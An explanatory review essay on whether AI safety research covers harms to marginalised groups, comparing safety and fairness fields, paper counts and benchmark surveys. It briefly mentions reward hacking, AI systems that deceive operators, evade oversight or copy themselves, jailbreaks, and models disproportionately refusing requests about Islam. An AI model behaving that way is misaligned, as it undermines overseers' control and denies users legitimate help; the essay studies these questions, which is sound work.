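# Does AI safety research protect marginalised groups, and why do fairness findings rarely reach products?

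## Two kinds of research that aim to protect people from AI

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next word or piece of a word. Chatbots such as ChatGPT run on these models, and companies also use them to sort job applications, moderate posts and summarise documents. Most researchers who want to protect people from harm by these systems work in one of two fields.

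Fairness research measures, explains or reduces unequal treatment of social groups by AI systems. Much of it concerns marginalised groups, meaning people whom existing social structures disadvantage, for example because of race, caste, disability, dialect or gender identity. *Whose Safety?* (Silva and Oduro, 2026) traces the field to studies that documented discrimination by face analysis, health care and web search systems already in use. Many writers treat fairness research as part of AI ethics, which also covers privacy, copyright and accountability.

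*Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) traces safety research to Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who argued that a machine far more intelligent than people could escape human control and cause a catastrophe. A 2016 paper, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, turned that worry into five engineering problems, including "reward hacking", where a system finds a way to score well without doing what its designers wanted. The two fields have since developed largely separately, with few shared authors.

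### How developers build and release a language model

The first stage is pretraining. A developer gathers an enormous amount of text, mostly from the web, and has the model repeatedly predict the next word. When a prediction is wrong, the training program adjusts the model's weights, which are the strengths of the connections inside it. The filtered text for GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, came to more than 570 gigabytes. Abid, Farooqi and Zou (2021) point out in *Persistent Anti-Muslim Bias in Large Language Models* that nobody can hand-pick the associations in a collection of that size. So the model learns grammar and facts, but also which words people on the internet tend to put next to "nurse" or "Muslim".

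Fairness researchers change the training text by adding material about groups that appear too rarely, or by removing or reweighting passages that carry stereotypes. Safety researchers often start from the trained network and try to work out what its internal signals represent, which they call interpretability.

The next stage is preference training, in which human or AI raters compare answers and mark the better one. A second model, the reward model, learns to predict those ratings, and the developer then trains the language model to give answers that the reward model scores highly. Much of a chatbot's behaviour comes from this stage, including its refusal of some requests. Preference training is central to safety research, which uses it to "align" a model, that is, to make it act as people intend. Developers can also use it to make a model fairer, for example by telling raters to mark down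 answers that contain stereotypes.

The developer then usually adds guardrails, which are filters or classifiers that block or flag a model's inputs or outputs as unsafe. Safety teams build these guardrails and attack them, and they call the attacks "red-teaming". Some fairness methods also work at this stage, for instance by replacing harmful words in an answer before the user sees it.

Last, the model becomes part of a product. The same model may help with homework in one place and rank job applicants in another, inside software that the model's developer did not write. When large developers release a new model, they commonly publish a system card, which reports the model's tests, risks and safeguards. Some also have a frontier safety framework, a policy that sets out which safeguards apply when a model has certain dangerous capabilities. Twelve companies published or updated such a framework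 in 2025, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the evidence that more than 30 countries and international organisations helped to guide.

Bias can enter at any of these stages. The survey *Bias and Fairness in Large Language Models* (Gallegos, Rossi and colleagues, 2023) traces it to the training data, the training procedure, evaluation and deployment. The last two are easy to overlook. An average test score can hide poor results for a particular group, and a company may use a model for a task nobody tested it on, perhaps without a person to check its decisions.

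### Bias, debiasing and two kinds of harm

Ghosh and Wilson (2025) argue in *Bias is a Math Problem, AI Bias is a Technical Problem* that researchers should distinguish bias from harm, which is a bad consequence for a person or group. In everyday speech a bias is a fault, but they say the word once meant only a slant, and that some slants do good. They imagine a model that gives older adults priority for flu shots, which treats ages unequally for a good reason.

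Most fairness research has the harmful kind in mind. Gallegos and colleagues define social bias as different treatment of, or different outcomes for, social groups, where the difference arises from historical and structural inequalities of power. To measure it, a researcher picks some outcome M and compares it across groups. A model meets the standard of "group fairness" when, for any two groups G and G′,

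|M(G) − M(G′)| ≤ ε

where ε is the largest gap that the researcher will accept. Suppose a screening program shortlists 30% of applicants from one group and 24% of equally qualified applicants from another. The gap is six percentage points, so the program passes if ε is ten points and fails if it is five. Mathematics cannot settle the choice of ε, nor whether M should be the shortlisting rate, the accuracy or the rate of wrongful rejections. A program can also pass for women and pass for Black applicants while it fails Black women, because the formula compares only the groups that someone has put into it.

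Debiasing means changing a model's data, training, internal workings or outputs to reduce a measured bias. Gallegos and colleagues call a model "debiased" once someone has applied a debiasing technique to it, whether or not the technique worked.

Researchers commonly divide the resulting harms into representational and allocative harms. Representational harm comes from how a system depicts a group, for example by stereotyping, demeaning or erasing it. A chatbot causes this kind of harm if it answers "I'm sorry to hear that" when a user mentions being an autistic father, because it treats autism as a misfortune. Allocative harm comes from withholding a resource or opportunity, such as a job or a loan, because of group identity. A résumé screener causes it by passing over qualified applicants from one ethnic group.

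Some cases don't fit clearly into either category. African American English (AAE) is a rule-governed variety of English that many Black Americans speak, and researchers often use it to test for dialect bias. Language-identification software has misclassified AAE phrases such as "he woke af" as non-English more often than equivalent phrases in standard American English. Gallegos and colleagues list this unequal performance as a representational harm, while Silva gives it a separate category. Under either classification, the user gets a worse service, and if the software feeds a hiring tool, the errors can also put AAE speakers at a disadvantage in hiring.

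### Safety in a narrow and a broad sense

"Safety" causes more trouble than "bias", because authors who use the word may be talking about quite different bodies of work.

In the narrow sense, safety research tries to align, interpret or secure highly capable models to prevent misalignment (a model pursuing aims that its makers did not intend), misuse, loss of control and catastrophe. Silva deliberately adopts a definition of this kind, reasoning that it determines which risks make companies act under their frontier safety frameworks. The broad sense also covers robustness, reliability and harmful content, and some authors include social harms. Gallegos and colleagues note that the harms in their list of biases could also go under "safety", which in chatbot research often means avoiding toxic or offensive language.

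Official usage has also changed. The 2025 edition of the *International AI Safety Report* covered bias, along with privacy, copyright and environmental effects, but the 2026 edition does not. Bengio and colleagues narrowed it to "emerging risks" at the frontier of AI capabilities and left fairness, among other broader concerns, to efforts such as a United Nations scientific panel. Their scope is still wider than Silva's because it includes unreliable answers and effects on jobs.

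Two careful studies can reach different totals for "safety research" without either being mistaken, because the count depends heavily on the definition. Roytburg and Miller sorted papers from major AI conferences using a broad definition of safety that included robustness and explainability. Silva found 4,317 of the same papers in a separate collection and compared the labels. Using a narrower screen, Silva classified only 27% of the 1,882 papers that Roytburg and Miller had called safety as safety, 31% as reliability, 32% as general machine learning and about 10% as ethics. The two studies agreed far more on ethics, where Silva kept 81% of the papers that Roytburg and Miller had put there.

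### One experiment that either field could claim

An experiment on GPT-3 shows why the definition matters. Abid and colleagues had the model complete the sentence "Two Muslims walked into a" 100 times. They counted 66 of the completions as violent because they contained a word from a fixed list, such as "shooting" or "bomb". Prompts about other religious groups produced far fewer violent completions. Adding a flattering sentence before the prompt, such as "Muslims are hard-working", lowered the rate, which fell to 20% with the six most effective adjectives. The rate for Christians was about 13 to 15% without an added sentence. GPT-3 is long out of date, and these figures don't describe any current chatbot.

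The study by Abid and colleagues measures a stereotype about a religious group, so it is plainly fairness research. It also tests whether a model produces violent text in answer to a harmless prompt, which would make it safety research in the broad sense. It probably does not qualify in the narrow sense, because it does not concern loss of control or catastrophe. Silva counts a paper on social bias in language models as ethics unless it treats the bias mainly as a safety problem of advanced models, for example through red-teaming, guardrails or tests of harmlessness. The study therefore goes to ethics, though it could have gone to safety if Abid and colleagues had run the same hundred completions as a red-teaming exercise. Silva accepts that this rule makes a finding that research on race sits in ethics "partly true by construction".

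Later work makes the boundary even harder to draw. Hemmatian and Varshney (2022), in *Debiased Large Language Models Still Associate Muslims with Uniquely Violent Acts*, repeated the experiment on a newer version of GPT-3, which OpenAI had fine-tuned to remove biased and toxic output. They saw few violent completions. When they replaced the names of the religions with common personal names associated with them, violent completions rose sharply, with a stronger bias against Muslims. A reader could reasonably assign the first result to safety, because a technique for making models harmless reduced the violent completions, and the second to fairness, because a bias test found those that remained. A reader could also reasonably put both results in one field.

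*MIRAGE* (Mohammad and Sheikh, 2026) gives models matched cases about Muslims and non-Muslims to judge in roles such as hiring screener and loan assessor. This shifts the question from representational harm to allocative harm, which is closer to the traditional centre of fairness research. *IslamicMMLU* (2026), a paper on how well models know Islam, cites a 2024 study in which models stereotyped Islam more than other faiths and also refused a disproportionate share of requests about it. Refusal is a safety behaviour, but it becomes a fairness problem when it affects one religion more than others.

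### The last mile, from the clinic to the chatbot

The last-mile gap is the distance between getting a method to work in research and getting it to work in a deployed system. Bias researchers took the phrase from medicine. In *The Last Mile*, Coiera (2019) divided the work of building a medical AI system into three stages. In the first mile, people collect, label and clean data. In the middle mile, they develop algorithms and test them on those data. They fit an algorithm into the work of a real clinic, and check what it changes there, only in the last mile.

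Coiera's example is thyroid cancer. A program may read thyroid scans as well as a specialist. But doctors already diagnose and treat too much thyroid cancer, so patients need gentler management, and reading scans more accurately does not provide it. Coiera saw several problems in this last stretch. Accuracy on a test is a poor guide to what happens to patients. Performance drops when the people in the clinic differ from the people in the data. And because no two organisations work alike, a tool that fits one hospital may not fit the next.

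In *Bridging the “last mile” gap between AI implementation and operation* (2020), Cabitza, Campagner and Balsano argued that the “last mile”, a phrase they took from Coiera, contains two gaps. The first, which they called the hiatus of human trust, lies between the program's advice and the doctor's decision. An accurate program achieves nothing if doctors distrust it or if it buries good advice under false alarms, and it can do damage if they follow it blindly. The second, the hiatus of machine experience, lies between care as doctors know it and the records the program learns from. Studies they cite find errors in roughly 5% of medical records, and doctors reading the same scan often disagree. Cabitza and colleagues thought that both developers and doctors had neglected this second gap.

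Medical researchers still use the phrase for two different failures. *A qualitative interview study investigating patient, health professional, and developer perspectives* (2026) applies it both to models that never reach a clinic and to models that reach one but don't improve outcomes.

Ghosh and Wilson applied the idea of the last mile to bias research in 2025, citing Cabitza and colleagues. They had reviewed ten years of papers on bias, few of which explained how to put their findings to use, and they wrote that real systems rarely adopt debiasing advances from academic research. Their use of the phrase differs slightly from Coiera's. In Coiera's scheme, "managing biases" is a middle-mile task, and a whole diagnostic system has to cover the last mile. For Ghosh and Wilson, a repair has to cover it, often a repair to a model that people already use. This also requires trust from different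 people, because engineers at a company have to believe that the repair works and is worth its cost before any user can benefit.

### The questions that Ghosh and Wilson left open

Ghosh and Wilson reviewed research on bias and harm, and did not set out to review safety research. They suggested, among other future work, studying how debiasing happens within AI safety. They asked whether work on "safer" AI differs from debiasing research in its coverage of marginalised groups, and whether it is less prone to a last-mile gap.

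They put the word "safety" in quotation marks there and did not choose between its senses, so anyone answering the first question has to say which sense they mean. The second question needs similar care, because a safety method may reach a product quickly, which would close the adoption gap, but whether it then protects marginalised users is a separate question that needs its own evidence.

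## The case that safety research leaves marginalised groups out

Mírian Silva and Serena Oduro took up coverage, the first of Ghosh and Wilson's two questions, in November 2026. They concluded that safety researchers provide almost none, at least for Black people. Silva did the work on a fellowship at the group Black in AI Safety & Ethics, and Oduro works at the research institute Data & Society. They use an argument from Black studies to explain why safety research would have this gap, and test it with a count of almost 70,000 conference papers. Their subject is anti-Blackness, roughly the treatment of Black people as less than fully human, so they did not count work on caste, disability or gender identity.

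### Whose harm counts as a catastrophe

The argument begins with a 2003 essay by the philosopher Sylvia Wynter. She wrote that the modern West treated one kind of person, the white, bourgeois man, as if he were the human being in general. She calls this figure Man and the substitution his "overrepresentation". Christian societies had defined people by contrast with God and the supernatural. In her account, secular Europeans replaced that contrast with one between rational humans and "subhuman" others. They counted Black and Indigenous people as subhuman, and used the distinction to justify colonialism and slavery.

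Wynter calls a society's working definition of the human a "descriptive statement". Silva and Oduro argue that the scope of AI safety also serves as one. Safety researchers say they want to protect humanity from catastrophe, so somebody has to decide what counts as a catastrophe. Leading developers have settled on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, and most of their frontier safety frameworks set no threshold for racial discrimination. Discrimination against Black patients or job applicants is still called "bias" rather than catastrophe, however many people it hurts. Developers build tests for the dangers on their list, and those tests influence which research can win funding and publication.

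Silva and Oduro conclude that severity cannot separate catastrophe from bias, because anti-Blackness served to justify slavery and colonialism, which were catastrophes. They think the distinction depends on who is harmed, and that safety researchers recognise harms as catastrophes when those harms would reach Man.

Critics cite remarks that two prominent researchers made in 2023. Geoffrey Hinton, who helped develop modern neural networks, called the prospect of machines overtaking people "a more serious threat to humanity than bias and discrimination". Max Tegmark, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, said that after extinction "all these other issues cease to even matter".

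Both remarks also fit the simpler explanation that Hinton and Tegmark were comparing the number of people at risk, since extinction would kill Black people too. Silva and Oduro reply that such a calculation never ranks a harm to one part of humanity as a catastrophe, and that the answer depends on who defines "catastrophe". The two explanations are hard to tell apart because they predict nearly the same list of dangers, since anything that threatens everyone also threatens Man. A better test would be a very large harm that falls almost entirely on a marginalised group. Silva and Oduro would say that anti-Blackness is such a harm. A defender of safety research's current scope would ask how much of it AI causes, and Silva and Oduro give no estimate.

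Other writers reach a similar conclusion without drawing on Wynter. Tech Policy Press' *Contesting AI Safety* argues that automated systems can harm marginalised groups while working normally, even if they seem to benefit "a more abstract, general subject". A hiring program can discriminate against women without malfunctioning. *Views on AI aren't binary* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2023) objects to using "safety" to refer only to human extinction, because this implies that biased policing is not a matter of safety for the people it affects.

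Fearnley and Habli make the opposite complaint in *Concept Creep in Safe Artificial Intelligence*, arguing that "safety" in AI has already stretched to cover milder harms and new kinds of harm. They compare current usage with the definition in safety science, an older discipline. Someone could accept their view and still think racial discrimination by AI is very serious, but want to call it something other than a safety problem.

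### The dispute over eugenics

Silva and Oduro also argue that safety researchers leave out anti-Blackness because of where their field came from. They rely on a 2024 paper by the AI researcher Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres, who coined the acronym TESCREAL for seven overlapping movements: transhumanism, Extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, Rationalism, Effective Altruism and longtermism. Effective altruists try to use evidence to do as much good as possible, and longtermists give great weight to the far future. The other movements mostly concern human enhancement, better reasoning, superhuman machines and the settlement of space.

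Gebru and Torres wrote mainly about the drive to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at most tasks. According to DAIR's *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a web page by Gebru's research institute, the values behind much of that drive are rooted in Anglo-American eugenics. Early eugenicists ranked people by supposed intelligence and tried to control who had children. Gebru and Torres think the TESCREAL movements inherited this idea of intelligence and now hope to build something more intelligent than any human. They also make an engineering argument, summarised in Jaiswal's *The TESCREAL Bundle* (2025), that nobody can build a safe AGI while its applications remain undefined.

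Critics have disputed both the history and the grouping. The blog post *Against TESCREALISM* calls the eugenics claim a genetic fallacy, the mistake of judging an idea by its origin. It argues that, by the same reasoning, anyone with a eugenicist great-great-grandfather would be a eugenicist.

Brennan, in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, does not answer the eugenics claim directly, but objects that Torres treats the seven movements as one ideology. An effective altruist can worry about advanced AI without accepting transhumanism. Brennan concedes that the label picks out assumptions shared by people who otherwise disagree completely, such as Eliezer Yudkowsky, who wants to pause AI research indefinitely, and the investor Marc Andreessen, who wants to speed it up. In Brennan's view, the real disagreement between Torres and the longtermists is a factual one about how likely AI is to cause human extinction.

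Bristow and colleagues use the philosopher John Rawls's distinction between a concept, such as justice, and the conceptions people have of it. They see the TESCREAL ideas as part of one conception of AI safety, which a person can reject without giving up the concept. They also note that the critics who coined the acronym admit they are unsure how many AI developers and researchers hold these beliefs.

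The genetic-fallacy objection defeats the inference that safety research is wrong because of its origins. Silva and Oduro make a further claim, that an old ranking of human worth still affects what today's safety researchers notice. Interviews or surveys might support this claim, but a count of papers cannot. The rest of their case does not depend on it, because a field could overlook racial harm for other reasons, such as its members' training or its funders' interests, and the effect on Black users would be the same.

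### How Silva and Oduro counted papers

Silva and Oduro collected the titles and abstracts of 69,290 papers that ten leading conferences accepted between 2020 and 2025, after dropping 54 papers without a usable abstract. Four of the conferences cover machine learning, three cover natural language processing (the branch of AI that deals with human language) and three cover ethics and society. The ethics conferences are small and published only 2.5% of the papers.

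Before reporting any results, they set out three expectations and the finding that would refute each one:

- Research on racial harm would stay out of the conferences where safety research appears. A rise in such research at the machine learning and language conferences, alongside the rise of safety, would refute this.
- Safety researchers would rely on evidence that they get by measuring models. This would fail if they used evidence from participants, deployed systems and audits about as often as ethics researchers do.
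- Researchers would describe racial harm as bias rather than as a safety problem, even when a safety measure causes it. This would fail if papers on racial harm described it in safety terms.

Silva and Oduro used language models to sort the papers. In the first stage, a DeepSeek model assigned each paper to one of four classes: ethics, safety, reliability and explanation, or general machine learning. They told it to choose ethics or safety when in doubt, because the second stage could remove wrongly included papers but not recover missed ones. The first stage kept 5,202 ethics papers and 3,172 safety papers.

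In the second stage, another version of the model coded those papers in more detail. It scored how central the ethics or safety concern was, from 1 for a side note to 3 for the primary goal. Silva and Oduro dropped the papers that scored 1, which left 4,226 ethics papers and 2,182 safety papers. For each, the model recorded the methods, the kinds of evidence, whether the abstract mentioned harm to people, and whether it described the harm in the vocabulary of safety, ethics, both or neither. To code race, the model first had to copy the phrase that showed how the authors dealt with it, then mark race as central, substantial, incidental or absent. Silva and Oduro call a paper "race-focused" if race is central or substantial, and they found 254.

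### What the count found

Safety research grew from 34 papers in 2020, or 0.5% of the total, to 1,282 papers in 2025, or 6.4%. Ethics research stayed between 5% and 7% throughout, and had slightly fewer papers than safety in 2025, with 1,213.

Work on race grew more slowly. The number of race-focused ethics papers rose from 17 to 69, but they remained 5–7% of ethics research. Of all 254 race-focused papers, 139 appeared at the three small ethics conferences and only 30 at the four machine learning conferences, which publish most safety research.

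Silva and Oduro consider their first expectation confirmed. The evidence is good for the machine learning conferences but weaker for the language conferences, which Silva and Oduro also call mainstream. The language conferences published the other 85 race-focused papers, a third of the total, although they account for only about a fifth of the corpus. Silva and Oduro give these figures only for the six years combined, so readers cannot tell whether work on race was increasing there.

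The table compares the two fields on the other main measures. A paper can count towards several rows.

| Share of papers | Safety (2,182 papers) | Ethics (4,226 papers) |
|---|---|---|
| Mention harm to people or social groups | 11.3% | 77.8% |
| Use automated metrics | 93.8% | 68.5% |
| Analyse a model's internal workings | 37.6% | 2.2% |
| Design attacks on a model | 21.4% | 3.5% |
| Study people | 1.1% | 10.5% |
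| Use data from participants | 1.1% | 9.8% |
| Use evidence from deployed systems | 0.8% | 4.8% |
| Carry out audits | 0.4% | 4.9% |
| Name Black or African-diaspora communities | 0% | 1.8% |

These figures support the second expectation. Safety researchers mostly score models on benchmarks, look inside them or attack them, and very few study people or systems in use. This matters because some harms are hard to find any other way. For example, researchers examined a health algorithm already in service and found that it was referring too few Black patients for extra care.

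Silva and Oduro slightly overstate it when they write that most research on harm to Black communities relies on evidence of this kind. Of the 77 papers that name those communities, 21% use participants, 19% use deployed systems and 14% use audits. These shares total 54%, so they cover a majority of the papers only if hardly any paper uses more than one of the three.

Part of the difference between the fields comes from their subject matter. Interpretability makes up 35% of the safety papers, and someone working out what a model's internal signals represent has no obvious reason to interview anybody. Researchers in red-teaming and alignment training, which make up another 37%, have less excuse for not interviewing people, because they decide what a chatbot should refuse and how it should answer, and both affect users directly.

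Only eight of the 2,182 safety papers mention race, and six of those mention it only as an attribute in a dataset. One of the other two presents an interpretability method for image generators and applies it to bias. The other draws on Indigenous ideas about knowledge to discuss the control of AGI. No safety paper names Black or African-diaspora communities.

The vocabulary is just as lopsided. Of the 254 race-focused papers, 245 have abstracts that describe the harm only in ethics terms. Three use safety terms, alone or with ethics terms, and six use neither. The 245 include several papers on harm from safety measures themselves, which found that detoxification, hate-speech classifiers or alignment training worked against racialised users, especially speakers of AAE. Silva and Oduro found one race-focused paper that argued in safety terms and named Black communities. That paper, by Becerra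 Sandoval and Jing, drew on the history of community work on road safety and appeared at an ethics conference.

Silva and Oduro were surprised by how little of the safety research dealt with catastrophe. Only 28 papers, or 1.3%, were mainly about controlling AI systems, scheming and deception, dangerous capabilities or biological risk. They take this as a sign that the field neglects even the dangers it warns about. But they excluded workshops, journals, preprints and company reports, and much of the work on catastrophic risk appears there. The conference papers are therefore probably an incomplete sample of safety research in the narrow sense they chose.

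### What the definitions settle in advance

Silva and Oduro classify most work on social bias as ethics, so they exclude most papers about racial bias from the safety class before counting. The finding that no safety paper makes race central follows largely from this choice, as they partly concede.

The scarcity of passing mentions of race is more informative. No rule would remove a red-teaming paper because its abstract said that an attack produced racist insults, or a paper on alignment training because it reported results for different racial groups. Either paper would have counted as mentioning race, and only eight papers mentioned it.

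The best evidence comes from a category that Silva and Oduro call harm and trustworthiness evaluations. Its definition covers tests for biased and unfair outputs, so it could have included work on race. None of its 91 papers has race as a central or substantial topic. About 6% of ethics papers focus on race, and at that rate the category would have contained about five such papers.

The figures on harm to people have a similar problem, which Silva and Oduro do not discuss. They define ethics as research on harms that AI systems cause to people and groups, so a high rate among ethics papers is almost guaranteed. An abstract that mentions only catastrophic risk or generic "harmful content" does not count as mentioning harm to people. A paper on stopping a model from helping someone to make a biological weapon could therefore be counted as not mentioning harm to people, although such a weapon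 would kill people. The comparison of 11.3% with 77.8% is about harm to society from AI in ordinary use, and the difference is still large when read that way. Only 2% of interpretability papers mention such harm, which lowers the safety figure, but without them it would still be only about 16%.

Silva and Oduro say that they tested their expectations with three measures that do not depend on how they classified the papers. But one of these, how often safety papers mention race, does depend on the classification, because someone has to decide which papers are safety papers before counting the mentions.

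The vocabulary measure is more independent because it covers all 254 race-focused papers, whatever their class. It isn't fully independent, though, because the model that coded the vocabulary had access to each paper's assigned class, and its prompt repeated the definitions of ethics and safety. Fairness research also uses the ordinary English words for racial harm, such as "bias" and "discrimination". A researcher who finds that a filter blocks too many posts in AAE will probably call the filter biased, whatever she thinks about the scope of safety. The researchers who wrote these papers chose their own words, and nearly all of them were doing ethics research. So the measure mainly records how people who study racial harm describe it, and provides only indirect evidence about what safety researchers would accept as a safety problem.

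The venue measure is the most reliable, because recording where a paper appeared requires no interpretation. About 34% of all fairness and ethics papers appeared at the three ethics conferences, compared with 55% of race-focused papers. But the count excludes papers that the first stage classed as reliability or general, such as a study of how well an image classifier performs on different skin tones. Those papers would appear mostly at machine learning conferences, so the true share of race-focused papers at the ethics conferences may be lower than 55%.

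A broader definition of safety could change the findings, since only 27% of the matched papers that Roytburg and Miller called safety met the narrow one, but the published coding is not enough to calculate by how much. Silva and Oduro suggest that readers who prefer a broader definition can add the reliability papers to the safety papers. This works for measuring the size of the field but not for race, which they coded only in the ethics and safety classes.

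*Brainrot* (2026), a paper on neglected AI risks, gives some idea of what a broader definition would include. It maps the safety topics that companies and AI conferences took up, with publication trends for 2022 to 2025, and lists "discrimination and hate speech" as a primary safety concern in generative AI from the beginning. It adds that a topic's prominence shows what people prioritise, whether or not they deal with the threat.

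### How reliable the labels are

To check the coding, Silva and Oduro had a second language model, from Google's Gemma family, code samples of the same papers. The two models disagreed most about which papers to confirm in the second stage. They gave the same answer for 85% of papers, but Cohen's kappa, a measure that corrects agreement for chance, was only 0.46. The formula is

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

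where pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement that chance alone would produce. With these figures, pₑ comes to about 0.72. Most papers pass this step, so two coders who said "yes" most of the time would often agree without reading anything. Kappa can be misleadingly low in this situation. Gwet's AC1, a similar statistic that copes better when one answer dominates, was 0.79. When one of the two authors reviewed the 34 disagreements on this step, the human label matched the original model's in 29.

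This uncertainty affects the claims about growth more than the claims about race. Silva and Oduro report that the confirmed share of safety papers was about 1.5 to 2 percentage points below the share that passed the first stage in every year. That gap matters much more when the confirmed share is 0.5% than when it is 6.4%, though they find it reassuring that the two shares rose in parallel. If the second stage had removed nothing, safety would have grown from roughly 2% of papers to roughly 8%, three or four times its original share rather than thirteen. The claim that safety overtook ethics in 2025 is also fragile across all ten conferences, where the difference was 69 papers. At the machine learning and language conferences alone, safety led by 1,255 papers to 836.

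The labels for race are better, with a kappa of 0.91 for whether a paper names Black communities. In the 12 cases where the models disagreed on this, the human reviewer found that the original model had missed four papers. The total of 77 is therefore a lower bound. It also leaves out some abstracts that only imply a community, for instance by referring to "dark-skinned patients". However, the reviewer checked only disagreements and so would have missed any errors that both models made.

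Relying on abstracts is probably the more serious limitation. Silva and Oduro did not look at the body of any paper, and they acknowledge that they measured what researchers choose to put forward. This could affect safety papers more than ethics papers. Researchers whose main subject is race will say so in the abstract, but a team that tests a guardrail on a dozen categories of harmful text, one of them racist abuse, may mention race only in a table. Silva and Oduro also left out the conferences' separate tracks for datasets and benchmarks, which often include papers introducing such tests. They plan to recode a sample from full texts, which would show how much the abstracts miss.

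### How companies describe safety

Silva and Oduro chose the definition of safety that developers act on. In *What is Safety?*, De, Lima and Zou (2026) looked at how the companies describe safety. They searched the websites of OpenAI, Google and Anthropic for seven words, including "safety", "harm" and "accountability", and collected 25 relevant documents from each company up to July 2025. They then analysed the documents using critical discourse analysis, a close reading of how language supports the power of particular people or institutions.

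Their findings support one part of Silva and Oduro's argument and complicate another. The companies did include bias in what they wrote about safety. Google, for example, listed the amplification of bias among the risks of AI. Companies' use of the word "safety" can therefore cover discrimination, even though most frontier safety frameworks leave it out. But De and colleagues also found that the companies wrote at length about dangers "beyond familiar concerns such as toxicity and bias", including bioweapons and systems that deceive their operators. Anthropic compared AI testing with radiation monitoring at nuclear power stations and with test flights for new aircraft. De and colleagues think the choice of risks often implied which harms should come first.

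They also describe how companies present themselves as the right people to make that choice. OpenAI announced a safety committee of board members, including chief executive Sam Altman, and its own technical and policy experts. The outside advisers it named were former cybersecurity and national security officials, among them a retired general. Google wrote that it listens to "representatives of affected communities" as well as to developers, experts and governments. De and colleagues doubt that such language gives outsiders much influence, because the companies still set the priorities.

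De and colleagues read only public documents, and a search engine's ranking determined which ones they saw. They did not count how often each risk appeared or find out how much money and staff time it received, so they cannot show that companies neglect bias in practice. They also defined safety to include inclusion, equitable access and accountability, a standard the companies had not promised to meet.

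The point about accountability applies under any definition. The companies wrote at length about preventing future harm, a responsibility they shared among themselves, users, governments and civil society. They were much vaguer about who must explain and answer for harm that has already happened. Someone who loses a job offer because of a biased screening program could learn from these documents that bias is a recognised risk, but would struggle to find out who owes her an explanation.

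## The case that safety research already covers, or rightly ranks, these harms

Silva and Oduro counted papers under a narrow definition of safety. Defenders of safety research can reply that the field is much broader than that definition and already includes harms to marginalised groups. Or they can defend the narrow scope, on the grounds that a catastrophe would be worse than discrimination and few people are working to prevent one. The first answer weakens the second, because stressing how much ordinary engineering the field contains makes it harder to claim that the field exists to prevent catastrophe.

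### A field broader than its reputation

Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025), in *AI Safety for Everyone*, argue that AI safety should be defined more broadly than the study of existential risk, the risk that AI could wipe out humanity. They think the narrow definition puts off researchers who care about safety for other reasons, misleads the public about the field, and may lead people who doubt the predictions of extinction to resist safety measures in general. In their view, AI safety continues the work of the engineers who made aircraft and medicines safer.

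To support this, they searched two databases of research on 1 November 2023 for papers about AI whose title, abstract or keywords contained a word beginning with "safe", "robust" or "align". They found more by following references from 11 influential papers. Out of nearly 2,800 candidates they kept 383, which they sorted into eight types of risk. From the most papers to the fewest, these are:

- noise and outliers, meaning errors and unusual examples in the data
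- lack of monitoring, where people cannot see what a system is doing or why
- system misspecification, where designers get the requirements wrong
- lack of control enforcement, which includes systems whose goals differ from what people want
- unsafe exploration, where a system does damage while it learns by trial and error
- adversarial attacks, where someone designs an input to make the system fail
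- non-stationary distributions, where the data change after training
- undesirable behaviour, such as a system tampering with its own goals

The papers on existential risk are in the last and smallest group. This is good evidence that peer-reviewed safety research is not mostly about extinction, although Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh left out most preprints and all the online forums where many safety researchers discuss their work.

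Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh's review isn't evidence that the field covers marginalised groups. None of its eight types of risk is discrimination. Social bias comes up once in the body of the review, near the end, where "potential biases embedded within AI systems" is the last of four concerns. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh then explain how the other three lead to harm, but do not return to bias. They did find some fairness research, such as FairRover, a tool for building fairer models, which they cite as a case of ethical design.

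Their method probably accounts for part of this gap. They did not search for "fair", "bias" or "discrimination", and they excluded papers that applied only to one narrow use of AI, which could rule out an audit of hiring software. The eight types also describe technical faults regardless of who is harmed, so research that affects a marginalised group could appear under almost any of them. For example, a person whose accent or face is rare in the training data is a statistical outlier. Training a model to cope with unusual inputs may help that person and training it to ignore unusual examples may harm them, but the review cannot distinguish between the two.

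Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh want more research on "sociotechnical" safety, which looks at a system together with the people and institutions around it. Laura Weidinger and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed such an approach in 2023, arguing that evaluators should test a model's outputs and also study how people use the system and what it does to society. This would bring much of fairness research into safety testing, since a model can pass every output test and still disadvantage a group because of how an employer uses it.

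### Bias in safety surveys, datasets and benchmarks

Researchers who study language model safety specifically give bias more prominence. *Large Language Model Safety* (Shi, Shen and colleagues, 2024) defines safety as developing and using these models without causing harm, and counts biased output as a harm. It divides the field into value misalignment, attacks, misuse and the risks of autonomous AI. Social bias is the first topic under value misalignment, before privacy and toxicity. By this definition, much debiasing research is already safety research.

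Röttger, Pernisi and colleagues (2024), in *SafetyPrompts*, also used a wide definition when they reviewed 144 open datasets for testing or improving the safety of language models. They found that 33 of them (23%) mainly concern bias against social groups. Bias datasets made up 14 of the 25 published between 2018 and 2021 (56%), but 19 of the 119 published between 2022 and December 2024 (16%). The number of new bias datasets rose slightly, from about four a year to about six, while the number of other safety datasets grew much faster.

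The 16% probably understates coverage, because another 53 datasets test several kinds of harm and some of those include bias. But the datasets do not cover all groups equally. Thirteen of the 14 early bias datasets test for gender bias, some along with race, religion or sexual orientation. More than three quarters of all 144 are only in English, so they can reveal little about prejudice that a model expresses in Hindi or Arabic. Röttger and colleagues also noticed a growing interest in "jailbreaks", which are prompts that trick a model into breaking its rules. They warn that such tests imitate skilled attackers and miss the risks to vulnerable people who use a chatbot with no bad intentions.

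A later count seems to show that bias gets more attention than catastrophic risks. *Bench-2-CoP* (Prandi, Suriani and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to compare 194,955 questions from six benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test questions, with the risks listed in the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. About 56,000 tested for discriminatory bias, and none tested whether a model could evade human oversight, copy itself or develop AI on its own.

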